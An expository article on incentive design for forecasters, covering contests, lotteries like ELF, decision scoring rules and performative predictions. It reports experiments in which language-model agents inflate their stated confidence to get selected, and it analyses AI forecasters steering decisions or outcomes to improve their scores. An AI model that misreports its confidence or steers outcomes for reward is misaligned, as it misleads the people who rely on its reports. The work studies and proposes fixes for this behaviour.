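Few organisations outside laboratories pay forecasters according to their scores. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) explain in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that most prefer a competition, because one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is cheaper to administer. Netflix offered $1 million to the team that best predicted its users' film ratings. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, gave "superforecaster" status to its top 2 per cent.

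Witkowski and colleagues show the problem with two forecasters and one event. The first forecaster believes the event has a probability of 0.8, the second believes 0.9, and whoever gets the higher Brier score wins. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so she expects to win with probability 0.2. If she instead reports anything above 0.9, she wins if the event happens, so she expects to win with probability 0.8. The false report lowers her expected Brier score, but she is rewarded only for scoring higher than the other forecaster.

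Her rival can reason the same way. If he expects her to report 0.95, his honest 0.9 will win only when the event doesn't happen, so he should report more than 0.95. If the organiser breaks ties with a coin toss, both do best to report 1, and the organiser can no longer tell their beliefs apart.

The best forecaster may even have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which three people forecast an event whose true probability is 0.5, and they report 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The person who reports 0.5 is exactly right, but one of the others beats her whether or not the event happens. If she reported 0 or 1 instead, she would win half the time.

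Lichtendahl and Winkler had analysed a more general case in 2007, in which two forecasters care partly about their scores and partly about a bonus for beating the other. Forecasters who care about their rank typically want to report more extreme probabilities than they believe, as Witkowski and colleagues summarise the result. How much this harms the organiser depends on what the forecasts are for. Lichtendahl and colleagues later found that, under a common model of shared and private information, a simple average of gamed forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues reply that other methods of combining forecasts outperform simple averaging in practice and can make use of honest reports.

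At least one winner has described gaming a contest. Kaggle, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, holds one each year on March Madness, the US college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries to find "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize", which meant a place in the top five. He put effort into strategy that could have gone into predicting basketball, though his account doesn't show how far his entry departed from his beliefs or whether he would have won without the strategy.

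### Longer contests

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, show that forecasters can still gain from misreporting when a contest covers many events. Organisers often assume they can't, because luck matters less over many events. In the paper's counterexample, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, while her rivals know nothing and say 0.5 each time.

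Suppose that each event has one outcome with a probability of 0.9, and that the informed forecaster knows which one it is. If she always reports r for the likelier outcome, she beats a rival who always reports 0.5 when the likelier outcome occurs in a share of events above the midpoint between r and 0.5. That share must exceed 70 per cent if she honestly reports 0.9, but only 60 per cent if she reports 0.7. In a contest with 12 events, switching from 0.9 to 0.7 lowers her expected lead but raises her chance of winning from 97.4 to 99.6 per cent.

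Monroe and colleagues prove that with these probabilities and at least 32 events, an expert does better by reporting 0.7 for every event than by staying within about 0.04 of her beliefs, provided her rivals stay close to theirs. Adding events never makes honest reporting her best choice, but her gain from hedging soon becomes negligible, because with 100 events an honest expert is almost certain to win. An organiser who only wants to identify the best forecaster therefore loses little, but one who wants to use the expert's probabilities may receive 0.7 when she believes 0.9.

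Weaker forecasters have the opposite incentive. A forecaster who would almost certainly lose by reporting honestly can submit extreme reports instead. These lower her expected total score but make it more variable, which improves her chance of finishing first.

Monroe and colleagues also find a case in which the contest works reasonably well. Two forecasters will report almost honestly if each thinks she has a fair chance of winning and luck has enough influence on their scores. A small increase in either one's score then raises her chance of winning by a roughly proportional amount, so the report that is best for her score is also nearly the best for winning. With three or more strong contenders, each has to beat the best of the others, and Monroe and colleagues expect exaggeration to return. They suggest showing less on public leaderboards, since people who know they are far ahead or far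 behind have the most reason to misreport.

### What a fixed rule cannot do

A different deterministic rule for choosing the winner would not completely solve the problem. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic contest is *strictly truthful*. In a strictly truthful contest, the honest report always gives a forecaster a better chance of winning than any other report.

The proof works by counting. Take a contest with one event, and hold the rivals' reports fixed. A forecaster's report can then make her win whatever happens, only if the event happens, only if it doesn't, or never. She can report any probability between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many reports but only these four possible results. Two different reports must therefore win in exactly the same cases, and a forecaster who believes one of them has the same chance of winning if she submits the other. With m events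 there are 2^m combinations of outcomes, and 2^(2^m) possible lists of the combinations in which she wins. That number is still finite, so the same argument holds.

The theorem shows that some lies don't reduce an entrant's chance of winning, which is weaker than showing that they increase it. Some deterministic contests are *weakly truthful*, meaning that nobody can gain by lying. One example is a contest whose organiser names the winner in advance, so the reports have no effect. Another gives the prize to the first entrant if she earns a point under the zero-one score, and otherwise to the second. The lie in the 0.8 and 0.9 example quadruples the chance of winning because of the particular rule that the highest score wins.

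### A lottery weighted by the scores

Because a deterministic rule can't be strictly truthful, Witkowski and colleagues choose the winner by lottery. The most obvious lottery, which gives each forecaster a chance of winning proportional to her score, rewards lying. Suppose one forecaster believes 0.5 and her only rival reports 1. If the event doesn't happen, the rival scores 0 and she wins whatever she reported, so her report affects her chances only if the event happens. By reporting 0.8 instead of 0.5, she raises her overall chance of winning from 71 to 74 per cent. Dividing by the total of the scores weights her score differently depending on the outcome, which is the same flaw that made Good Judgment Open's rule improper.

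Their *Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism*, or ELF, adds and subtracts instead of dividing. For a single event it has four steps.

1. Score each forecaster with a strictly proper rule whose scores lie between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the squared error.
2. Give each of the n forecasters a starting chance of 1/n.
3. Subtract the average score of the other forecasters from each forecaster's own score, divide the difference by n, and add the result to her starting chance.
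4. Draw the winner using these chances.

The adjustments cancel across the group, so the chances add up to 1. With two forecasters, each forecaster's chance of winning is one half plus half the difference between her score and her rival's. The table shows the chances for the forecaster who believes 0.8 when her rival reports 0.9.

| Her report | Chance if the event happens | Chance if it doesn't | Overall chance under ELF | Overall chance if the highest score wins |
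|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.485 | 0.585 | 0.505 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.504 | 0.454 | 0.494 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.505 | 0.405 | 0.485 | 0.80 |

Honesty is best under ELF because her report can't affect her rival's score. It changes her chance of winning only through her own score, which is strictly proper. This is true even if she thinks her rival knows more than she does. Some earlier designs multiply a forecaster's score by a number based on other people's reports. Those reports tend to be higher when the event is going to happen, so the multiplier again depends on the outcome. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, an expert who believes the probability is 0.8 does best under such a design by reporting 0.843.

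The drawback of ELF is that the worse forecaster often wins. If the true probability in the table is 0.8, the forecaster who knows it wins only 50.5 per cent of the time. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, no strictly truthful contest between two forecasters on one event can favour the better forecaster more strongly without sometimes favouring the worse one. ELF also cannot use the log score, which can fall to minus infinity and so would produce negative chances of winning.

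With several events, the organiser can average each forecaster's chances of winning across the events and hold one draw. This is strictly truthful even if the events are related, but nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster in a field of 100 has at most a 2% chance of winning. Alternatively, the organiser can hold a separate lottery for a point on each event and give the prize to whoever collects the most points. As the number of independent events grows, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches 1. This method is strictly truthful if forecasters think they can't learn anything about one event from information about the others. The organiser can announce outcomes along the way, but must collect every report before drawing any points.

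The point lottery can need an impractically large number of events. With 100 forecasters, a perfect one facing 99 hopeless ones has only a 2 per cent chance of winning each point. After 100 events she expects two points, and at least one of her rivals will probably have four or more by luck. Frongillo and colleagues give formulas for the number of events that guarantee a good choice of winner. An organiser might want a 95 per cent chance of picking someone within 0.1 of the best on the Brier scale. With 442 entrants, the number in Kaggle's 2017 basketball contest, about 1,800 events are enough if everyone is honest and the highest score wins. The guarantee for the point lottery requires about 2.3 million. Entrants in the Kaggle contest had to predict 2,278 possible pairings, but a knockout tournament among 68 teams has only 67 games.

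Frongillo and colleagues reduce the number of events needed by accepting small lies. Each forecaster's chance of winning is proportional to e^(k × her total score), where k is a small number the organiser chooses. Any report further than 4k from her belief is worse for her than some other report, whatever her rivals do. With k = 0.0025, reports stay within 0.01 of beliefs, and about 196,000 events are enough for the same 442 entrants. Most contests have far fewer events, though real contests may need fewer than these worst-case guarantees require.

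### Cut-offs on the report

Unlike a contest, which compares scores after the outcomes are known, a cut-off applies to the report itself. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study systems in which several language-model agents each offer material for a task and state the probability that it is relevant. A coordinator uses only the material from the most confident agents. A selected agent gains a benefit b, such as credit or influence. The platform also rewards each agent with a Brier score multiplied by a weight η, and b is measured in the same units as this reward.

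Suppose an agent's belief is a distance d below the cut-off. Reporting the cut-off instead of the belief lowers the expected Brier score by d², so it costs the agent ηd² and earns it b. Exaggerating therefore pays whenever

b > ηd².

For a belief of 0.55 and a cut-off of 0.60, d is 0.05 and d² is 0.0025. With η = 1, the agent gains by claiming 0.60 if selection is worth more than 0.0025. If selection is worth 0.1, every agent with a belief between about 0.28 and 0.60 gains by claiming 0.60. A weight of 40 is just enough to deter the agent at 0.55, but an agent at 0.59 requires a weight of 1,000. As Zhou and colleagues point out, no finite weight deters every agent, because an agent just below the cut-off can get the full benefit of selection by telling a small lie, for which the penalty is close to zero.

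An agent whose belief is below a known, fixed cut-off has no reason to report anything higher than the cut-off, so an auditor can look for a cluster of reports at that value. A platform that knows b can also raise the cut-off. If it wants agents with beliefs of at least 0.60, and b is 0.1 and η is 1, a cut-off of about 0.92 selects exactly those agents, though many of their reports will still be false. Raising the cut-off doesn't work when the platform takes the top few agents, because the cut-off then depends on what the other agents report.

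Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, notes that hiding the cut-off or randomising the decision weakens the incentive to lie without removing it. Suppose the platform selects each agent with a probability equal to its report. With the same values of b and η, every agent does best to report b/(2η) = 0.05 above its belief. With a sharp cut-off, some agents exaggerate by as much as 0.32 and others report honestly.

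### Language-model agents competing for two places

Zhou and colleagues tested whether language models respond to this incentive, using 200 web-search tasks. In each task, six agents (two copies each of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) competed for two places. They kept each agent's material and initial confidence fixed, then asked the same model for a final confidence under different descriptions of the payoff. One group of requests mentioned no incentive, to measure how much the answers change just from asking again.

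When the payoff depended only on selection, stated confidence rose by 0.218 compared with the neutral request. Of the agents whose initial confidence was below the cut-off, 95.8 per cent crossed it. Adding a Brier score to the payoff reduced the rise to 0.070 and the share crossing to 51.6 per cent. No agent crossed under the neutral request, although answers still moved up or down by 0.185 on average.

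The Brier score kept more agents below the cut-off than the formula predicts. Zhou and colleagues set both the benefit and the Brier weight to 1, so crossing raised the expected payoff at practically any distance. An agent that calculated correctly would always have crossed, but nearly half of the eligible agents did not. When the researchers gave the models a table of the expected payoff for each possible report, the share crossing under the Brier score rose from 51.6 to 75.3 per cent. In the urn experiment by Danz and colleagues, people who saw the odds also misreported more, even though honesty paid best, whereas these models misreported more because the table correctly showed that doing so would raise their expected payoff.

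The models' instructions described the payoffs, much as a contract would for a forecaster, but the experiment did not train the models on their scores. The results show that current models will exaggerate when told that exaggerating would increase their payoff, but not how quickly reinforcement learning would produce the same behaviour.

### Deducting the benefit

If the platform knows what selection is worth to an agent, it can deduct that amount from the agent's payment upon selection. Boutilier worked out this fix using the example of a mayor choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. She rents the hall if the forecast probability of rain is above a threshold, and the hall's owner pays the weather forecaster a kickback when she does. The mayor pays the forecaster a strictly proper score, minus the value of the kickback whenever she rents the hall. The deduction cancels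 the kickback, so honest reporting is again his best strategy. In this example, everyone can see whether it rained, whichever venue she chose. Other methods are needed when the decision determines which outcome anyone observes.

The forecaster doesn't need to know the mayor's threshold, as long as he trusts her to make the deduction. But the deduction can make his expected payment negative, and she may then have to add a fixed sum to persuade him to take part. Boutilier proves that every strictly proper payment in this setting is a strictly proper score minus the forecaster's benefit from the decision.

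Zhou and colleagues tested this rule, which they call *compensated proper scoring*, alongside *audited pivot scoring*, which adds two terms. One credits a selected agent if its material proves relevant, and the other charges it for the place it takes from others. With a single place worth 1, the charge is the highest report among the other agents. Suppose an agent believes its material has a 0.55 chance of being relevant and overreports to displace an agent that reported 0.60. It expects a credit of 0.55 and pays a charge of 0.60, so it loses 0.05 on top of the Brier loss of about 0.0025. Small lies near the cut-off are therefore penalized much more heavily. The platform checks only a random sample of the material and scales up the payments to keep their expected values the same.

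| Payment | Payoff table shown | Average change from initial confidence | Crossed the cut-off | Same selection as with initial confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection benefit only | No | 0.387 | 95.8% | not reported |
| Benefit plus Brier score | No | 0.225 | 51.6% | not reported |
| Benefit plus Brier score | Yes | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0.0% |
| Compensated proper scoring | Yes | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
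| Audited pivot scoring | Yes | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Both compensated payments removed almost all the exaggeration. However, Zhou and colleagues tested them on language models only with the payoff table, where a model only had to find the largest number, so the experiment doesn't show whether models would work out for themselves that honesty had become the best strategy. In a separate test, a program chose the report with the highest payoff for each agent. Search result quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.328 with an uncompensated Brier score and 0.452 with audited pivot scoring. Selecting agents by their initial confidence gave 0.453.

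These guarantees depend on the platform knowing the benefit exactly. If it deducts too little, agents just below the cut-off still gain by exaggerating their confidence, and if it deducts too much, agents just above gain by understating it to avoid selection. When Zhou and colleagues set the assumed benefit 5 per cent off, the program's reports reproduced the original selection in about 15 per cent of cases under compensated proper scoring and 46.5 per cent under audited pivot scoring. With the correct benefit, both figures were at or near 100 per cent.

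Under the threshold formula, even such a small error matters. If selection is worth 0.1 and the platform deducts 0.095, a benefit of 0.005 remains. With η = 1, an agent under compensated proper scoring still gains by lying to cross the cut-off from up to √0.005, or about 0.07, below it, compared with 0.32 when there is no deduction. Removing 95 per cent of the benefit shortens the range of profitable lies by only 78 per cent. Benefits that the platform can't observe, such as a payment from an outside party, leave the same kind of incentive to lie, and Zhou and colleagues exclude them from their guarantee.

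## Reports that decide or change which outcome is observed

The mayor could score the rain forecast whichever venue she chose, but the company deciding between solar and wind can score its adviser's forecasts only for the project it picks. The adviser's report therefore also influences which of her forecasts will be scored.

Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* that no scoring formula can be strictly proper if the company's decision rule is deterministic.

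The proof compares two beliefs that both give solar a 0.6 chance, but one gives wind 0.2 and the other 0.3. Suppose the company picks solar whichever of these beliefs the adviser reports. Then, because the beliefs agree about solar, each report has the same expected score under both beliefs. Strict properness requires the report of 0.2 to have the higher expected score when the adviser believes 0.2, and the report of 0.3 to have the higher one when she believes 0.3. Both cannot be true, because neither report's expected score depends on which of the two beliefs she holds.

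No decision rule can avoid every such pair of reports if each project has three possible probabilities, which makes nine possible reports. Of the three reports that share a solar probability, at most one can lead the company to pick solar, since two would form such a pair. So at most three of the nine reports can lead to solar. By the same argument, at most three can lead to wind. That leaves at least three reports for which the company could pick neither project without forming such a pair.

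### Steering towards a predictable failure

The most natural decision rule is to take the action with the highest reported chance of success. In Othman and Sandholm's example, the adviser knows that one action has a 0.5 chance and another a 0.25 chance. Her score is 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. If she is honest, the company takes the better action and she expects 1 + log 0.5, or 0.70. Suppose she instead reports 0.2 for the better action and 0.25 for the worse one. The company takes the worse one, and she expects

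1 + 0.25 · log 0.25 + 0.75 · log 0.75 = 0.756.

She gains because a project that will probably fail is easier to predict than a coin toss. An auditor who compared her scored forecasts with the outcomes would find her well calibrated, because her forecast for the action taken is honest and her false forecast was about an action that nobody tried.

A related problem arises in *decision markets*, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed. Traders forecast the result of each possible action, the decision maker acts on the final forecasts, and the organiser cancels all bets on the actions not taken. Each trader earns the score of her forecast minus the score of the forecast she replaced, so she profits by correcting other people's mistakes.

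In an example from Chen and colleagues, the market gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If she corrects the solar forecast and leaves wind alone, the company invests in wind, where she has changed nothing, and she earns 0. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar and the market pays her for the correction. The example's quadratic score is twice the Brier score plus a constant, so she expects to earn twice the square of the correction, 2 · (2/3 − 1/3)² = 2/9. The company then has a 1/3 chance of profit instead of 2/5. A trader like this steers the company towards the action whose market forecast is most wrong, whether or not that action is the most predictable one.

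### Paying more for success

The company mainly needs the adviser to rank the best action first and give an honest forecast for it, and may not need honest forecasts for the other actions. Othman and Sandholm call a score that achieves this *quasi-strictly proper*. With a single adviser, a deterministic decision rule can have such a score.

Suppose the company pays f(r) if the chosen action succeeds and g(r) if it fails, where r is the reported chance for that action, and suppose that f and g form a strictly proper rule. The most the adviser can expect from an action with a chance p is then the height of the honest-score curve at p,

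T(p) = p · f(p) + (1 − p) · g(p).

She gets this by reporting p for that action and something lower for the others. So she steers towards the action with the highest T(p), but the company wants the one with the highest p. These are always the same action only if T rises with p over the whole range from 0 to 1.

The tangent to this curve at p runs from g(p) at one end to f(p) at the other, so its slope is

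T′(p) = f(p) − g(p).

Steering stops when success always scores higher than failure for the same report, except possibly at isolated points such as p = 0, where the scores may be equal. The Brier and log scores fail this condition because they treat the two outcomes alike. Under both, the expected score of an honest report falls as the probability of success p rises to 0.5, then increases. An adviser choosing between two actions with success probabilities below 0.5 therefore prefers the one less likely to succeed.

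A small change repairs the Brier score. Let the company add a bonus of 1 whenever the action succeeds, so that f(p) = 1 − (1 − p)² and g(p) = −p². Then f(p) − g(p) = 2p, which is positive for every p above 0, and

T(p) = p · (2p − p²) − (1 − p) · p² = p².

The bonus depends only on the outcome, so it doesn't affect which report is best for a given action.

| Adviser's expected score | If the company takes the 0.5 action | If it takes the 0.25 action |
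|---|---|---|
| Log score plus 1 | 0.70 | 0.756 |
| Brier score | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| Brier score plus 1 for success | 0.25 | 0.06 |

A bonus b below 1 is not enough, because the slope, 2p − 1 + b, is then negative near p = 0. With a bonus of 0.5, for example, the adviser expects −0.04 from an action with a 40 per cent chance of success and −0.005 from one with a 1 per cent chance, so she steers the company towards the action that will almost certainly fail. A reward for a language model's answer and its stated confidence has to meet the same condition, because the model chooses which answer the developer will score.

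The repaired rule gives the adviser no reason to be accurate about the actions she ranks lower, as long as she keeps them below the best one. It also doesn't help in a decision market. Each trader earns the difference between two scores for the same outcome, so the bonus appears in both and cancels out.

### Giving every action a chance

Chen and colleagues show that the company can restore full strict properness by choosing at random, giving every action some chance, and adjusting the scores. The chance can be tiny for actions that look bad. After drawing an action and observing its outcome, the company divides the adviser's score by the chance the action had. The forecast for an action with a 5 per cent chance is scored one time in twenty on average, with twenty times the weight. The two cancel, so in expectation the adviser earns what she would have earned if the company had tried every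 action and scored every forecast.

Chen and colleagues compare the company to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know which questions the assistant favours, they will neglect the others. They have no reason to neglect any question if each has some chance of being marked and the assistant divides the mark by that chance.

In the solar and wind market, the honest trader now expects 2/9, or 0.22, for correcting the solar forecast, whatever the company does. If she also claims that wind has no chance, her expected total falls by 2 · (2/5)² = 0.32, to −0.10, because the company might build the wind farm anyway. The company doesn't have to publish its decision rule in advance. It can choose the chances after reading the final forecasts, provided the traders trust it to give every option a nonzero chance and to divide the scores correctly.

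The company must sometimes take an action it believes is worse. If it takes the action with a 0.25 chance of success instead of the one with a 0.5 chance one time in a hundred, its overall chance of success falls by only 0.0025, but some actions are too harmful to take even that often. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a promise to take such actions may not be credible. Hudson (2025) adds in *Joint Scoring Rules* that human decision makers may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose each action, and the division requires those probabilities.

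Giving an action a small chance of being chosen also makes its score noisy. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, point to the high variance of the payments and the large worst-case losses for whoever pays them. If the 0.25 action has a 1 per cent chance, a Brier penalty of 0.56 is divided by 0.01 and becomes 56. Even an honest adviser's score on that action then has a standard deviation of about 2.9, up from 0.22. Measuring its average equally well therefore takes about 170 times as many decisions, which in machine learning means more training data.

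Randomising doesn't address benefits that come from the decision itself. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* that this repair is unavailable when the agent values approval for its own sake, because the company can divide only the payments it makes.

### Paying for a recommendation

The company can ask one adviser which action to take, instead of asking for a forecast of every action, and pay her a percentage of the profit. She then wants the same thing as the company, so it can follow her advice every time. Chen and colleagues work out when a decision maker can design such a payment. The adviser's best expected score is again a maximum of straight lines, so it is convex in the probabilities of the outcomes, and the decision maker's preferences must fit some convex function. Preferences based on expected profit or expected utility qualify. A manager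 who would rather toss a coin between two branches than favour either one has preferences that don't qualify, because the value of a convex function at a mixture is never higher than its values at both of the things mixed.

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, describe every proper payment of this kind as giving or selling the adviser shares in the project. Under the Brier score with its bonus, for example, an adviser who reports p in effect buys 2p shares for a total of p², and each share is worth 1 if the action succeeds. The per-share price of each further fraction rises steadily from 0 to 1, and she stops buying when it reaches her own estimate of the chance of success. Her purchase therefore reveals her estimate, and owning the shares makes her want the best action.

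With only two outcomes, the chance of success fully describes an action. With more outcomes, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the company can strictly reward honesty only about the recommended action's expected utility, and not also about, say, the risk of bankruptcy. Suppose two projects have the same expected profit, but one is safe and the other is a gamble, and the adviser expects a higher payment for recommending the safe one because its result is easier to forecast. The adviser will then still recommend the safe project when its expected profit is slightly lower, which is the wrong choice. To prevent this, the payment must have the same expected value for all projects with the same expected profit. The honest-score curve then has straight stretches, and the rule is only weakly proper about everything except the expected profit.

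A more extreme example from the same paper uses the quadratic score. The best action leaves several outcomes equally likely, and another action always leads to a bad outcome. If the best action has four equally likely outcomes, the adviser expects a score of 0.25 for recommending it and 1 for recommending the action that always ends badly.

If there are several experts, the company must also stop them from short selling, which would let them profit if the project went badly. Hudson's main objection to this approach is that the company has to state its utility function. This is easy for a firm that wants profit, but it may be very hard when an AI system advises on decisions with many kinds of consequences. The payment can also fail if the action changes what the decision maker wants or is able to report.

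Wang and Pfeiffer avoid both random decisions and shares by scoring forecasts against something other than the outcome. In their main design, the decision maker has private evidence about one of the actions, such as the result of a small trial, and experts forecast that evidence. The evidence doesn't depend on her decision, so she can score the experts and still take whichever action looks best. In their simulations, the evidence is favourable with probability 2/3 if the action will succeed and 1/3 if it will fail. Learning agents trained this way performed about as well as a statistical model given all the agents' information.

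The evidence must be independent of the experts' information given the true outcome, and the decision maker must report the evidence honestly. Weak evidence also weakens the incentive to be honest. In the simulated case, an expert who believes an action will succeed with probability p should forecast favourable evidence with probability 1/3 + p/3. A lie about p changes this forecast by only a third as much as it changes p, so it lowers the expert's expected score by only a ninth as much as it would if the decision maker scored forecasts against the outcome itself.

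### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast can also change the probability of the event it predicts. A published prediction of inflation may lead people to buy goods early, which pushes prices up. Researchers call such forecasts *performative*. An honest performative forecast is a *fixed point*, a probability that is still correct after everyone has reacted to it. There may be several fixed points, or none.

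In an example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is r, the probability of a run becomes

r − 1.5 · (r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9),

so forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all honest. Under the Brier score, none of them is the best forecast.

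| Forecast of a run | Probability of a run after the forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.090 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.240 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.090 |
| 1 | 0.946 | −0.054 |

A system that maximised its expected score would report that a bank run was certain, which would make one very likely, even though honestly forecasting a 0.1 probability would have kept the bank fairly safe.

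The convexity theorem explains why forecasters prefer extreme outcomes. If a forecaster can choose among several fixed points, she prefers the one where the honest-score curve is highest. A convex curve is highest at one end of any range, so she chooses either the highest or the lowest available probability. Under a score that treats the two outcomes alike, she picks whichever is further from one half. Scoring rules reward knowledge by giving higher scores when the outcome is predictable, which also gives a forecaster who can influence the outcome a reason to make it predictable.

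Even the preferred fixed point is usually not the best report, because the same curve usually has a nonzero slope there. Moving slightly away from an honest forecast barely lowers the expected score in itself, because the expected score is flat at its peak. But the misreport also shifts the probability of the event slightly, which changes the expected score at the rate T′(p). The forecaster can therefore gain by moving one way or the other unless T′(p) is zero or her forecast has no influence. A strictly convex curve has at most one point where the slope is zero, so no strictly proper rule removes this incentive at every probability. A T that rose throughout removed the incentive to steer between actions, but here it gives the forecaster a reason to push the probability up.

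*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives a simple model in which an event's probability moves some fraction of the way towards the forecast. Suppose the probability would be 0.6 without the forecast's influence, and the fraction is 0.4. The honest forecast is 0.6, but the best forecast under the Brier score is 0.8, which raises the event's probability to 0.68. For probabilities below one half, the forecaster understates instead. If extreme forecasts push the probability back towards one half, as when supporters of a candidate who seems sure to win stay at home, the forecaster gives less extreme forecasts to avoid making the result harder to predict.

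Chan also considers fining forecasters when an audit finds a misreport, with larger lies more likely to be detected. The fines bring forecasts closer to the truth, but no fine is large enough to make honesty optimal unless the probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. The expected fine for a very small lie is nearly zero, as the Brier penalty was for agents just below a cut-off.

Oesterheld and colleagues measured the errors in a simulation with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated patterns of influence. The best-scoring forecast was, on average, a Euclidean distance of 0.10 from the probabilities that resulted and 0.15 from the honest fixed point.

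For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a suitable strictly proper rule can make the error as small as the designer likes. As long as the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, the gap between the forecast and the resulting probability equals the strength of the influence times T′/T″, where T″ is the curvature. An exponential curve, T(p) = e^(kp), makes this ratio 1/k. But such a rule penalizes lies very unevenly across probabilities. If changing the forecast moves the probability by half as much, keeping the gap to 0.01 takes k = 50, and a small lie near 2/3 then lowers the expected score about 4,200 times as much as the same lie near 1/2. A model trained on that reward could learn very little about events with probabilities near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that can guarantee such small errors has these extreme differences, and that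 with three or more outcomes no rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

Training can avoid the problem by treating the outcomes as given. Developers collect outcomes that followed the current forecasts, adjust the model to predict those outcomes, and repeat. This procedure doesn't compare the outcomes that different forecasts would have produced, so it doesn't reward the model for reaching one fixed point rather than another. In the bank example, a forecast that starts below 0.6 settles at 0.1, and one that starts above 0.6 settles at 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that several procedures of this kind lead to honest forecasts under suitable conditions. Hudson warns that models could still learn to influence outcomes, for example if they search for the forecast with the highest expected score or if developers keep whichever models scored best in use.

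Repeated training also fails if there is no fixed point. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. One type of patient has a 90 per cent risk without extra care and a 20 per cent risk with it. If the model forecasts 90 per cent, the patient gets extra care and the risk falls to 20 per cent. Retrained on that result, the model forecasts 20 per cent, the patient gets no extra care, and the risk returns to 90 per cent, so the forecast keeps swinging across the threshold. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70 per cent, just low enough that the patient gets no extra care.

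### Taking predictability out of the score

The unit could instead ask for two forecasts, the risk with extra care and the risk without it. The correct values, 20 and 90 per cent, don't depend on what the predictor reports. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) prove in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that this holds whenever the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision. But they also prove that ordinary proper scores can still reward incorrect forecasts, because the predictor can steer the decision. Under the Brier score, an honest forecast has an expected score of −0.16 if the patient gets extra care and −0.09 if not. The predictor can therefore expect a better score by falsely claiming that extra care would raise the risk above 90 per cent, which leads the unit to withhold it.

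For a forecast r and an actual risk q under the option chosen, the expected Brier penalty is again

(r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The incentive to steer comes from the second term, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is. A predictor that can influence the decision can reduce this term by making the outcome more certain.

One solution from Boeken and colleagues is to score an unbiased estimate of the first term alone. For example, suppose the unit treats two similar patients in the same way and their outcomes, y₁ and y₂, are independent. The penalty (r − y₁)(r − y₂) then averages exactly (r − q)². A predictor that is honest about the chosen option expects a penalty of zero whichever option that is, so steering the unit's choice doesn't change its expected penalty. Any outside interest in the decision could therefore still lead it to steer. Their other solution, for decision makers with a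 known utility function, adds a suitably scaled proper score to a reward based on that utility. The Brier score with a bonus for success has this form.

Hudson removes the second term by using two or more predictors. Each predictor's reward is its own strictly proper score minus the average of the others' scores, all computed on the action taken, so the rewards add up to zero. The second term is the same for every predictor, so it cancels out. If all the predictors are honest, each has an expected reward of zero whatever the decision maker does.

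This alone wouldn't stop them from all giving the same false forecast, so Hudson pairs the score with a decision rule. For each action, the decision maker uses the most favourable forecast that anyone gave, then takes the action that looks best. Suppose two predictors under the Brier score forecast the earlier actions, which have chances of 0.5 and 0.25. If one reports 0.2 for the better action, the other can report 0.5, and the decision maker will take that action. The first predictor then expects to lose 0.09, and the honest one expects to gain 0.09. If one claims 0.6 for the worse action, the decision maker takes it, but the other can report 0.25 and expect to gain 0.12.

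Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, meaning a set of reports where no predictor can score better by changing only their own, the decision maker takes the best action and all the forecasts for it are honest. The decision is deterministic, and the decision maker doesn't have to write down a utility function. Hudson's 2024 preprint of *Joint Scoring Rules* also proves that no other symmetric scoring rule can achieve this. Forecasts for the actions not taken may still be false. If the decision maker needs honest forecasts for those actions too, she can randomise, but only among actions she would accept if she knew the truth, whereas the method of Chen and colleagues gives even disastrous actions some chance of being taken.

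The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Without this assumption, a predictor can again gain by steering the company's choice. Suppose both predictors know that wind has a 0.40 chance of profit. Solar's chance is 1/3, but only one predictor knows this, and the other honestly reports 0.20. If the informed predictor is honest too, the company chooses wind and both expect a score of zero. If it instead reports 0.41 for solar, the company chooses solar. The informed predictor is then off by 0.08 and its rival by 0.13, so it expects to gain about 0.012 by steering the company to the worse project. Like the last trader in the decision market, it gains where its rival is most wrong. Hudson lists predictors with different information as an open problem.

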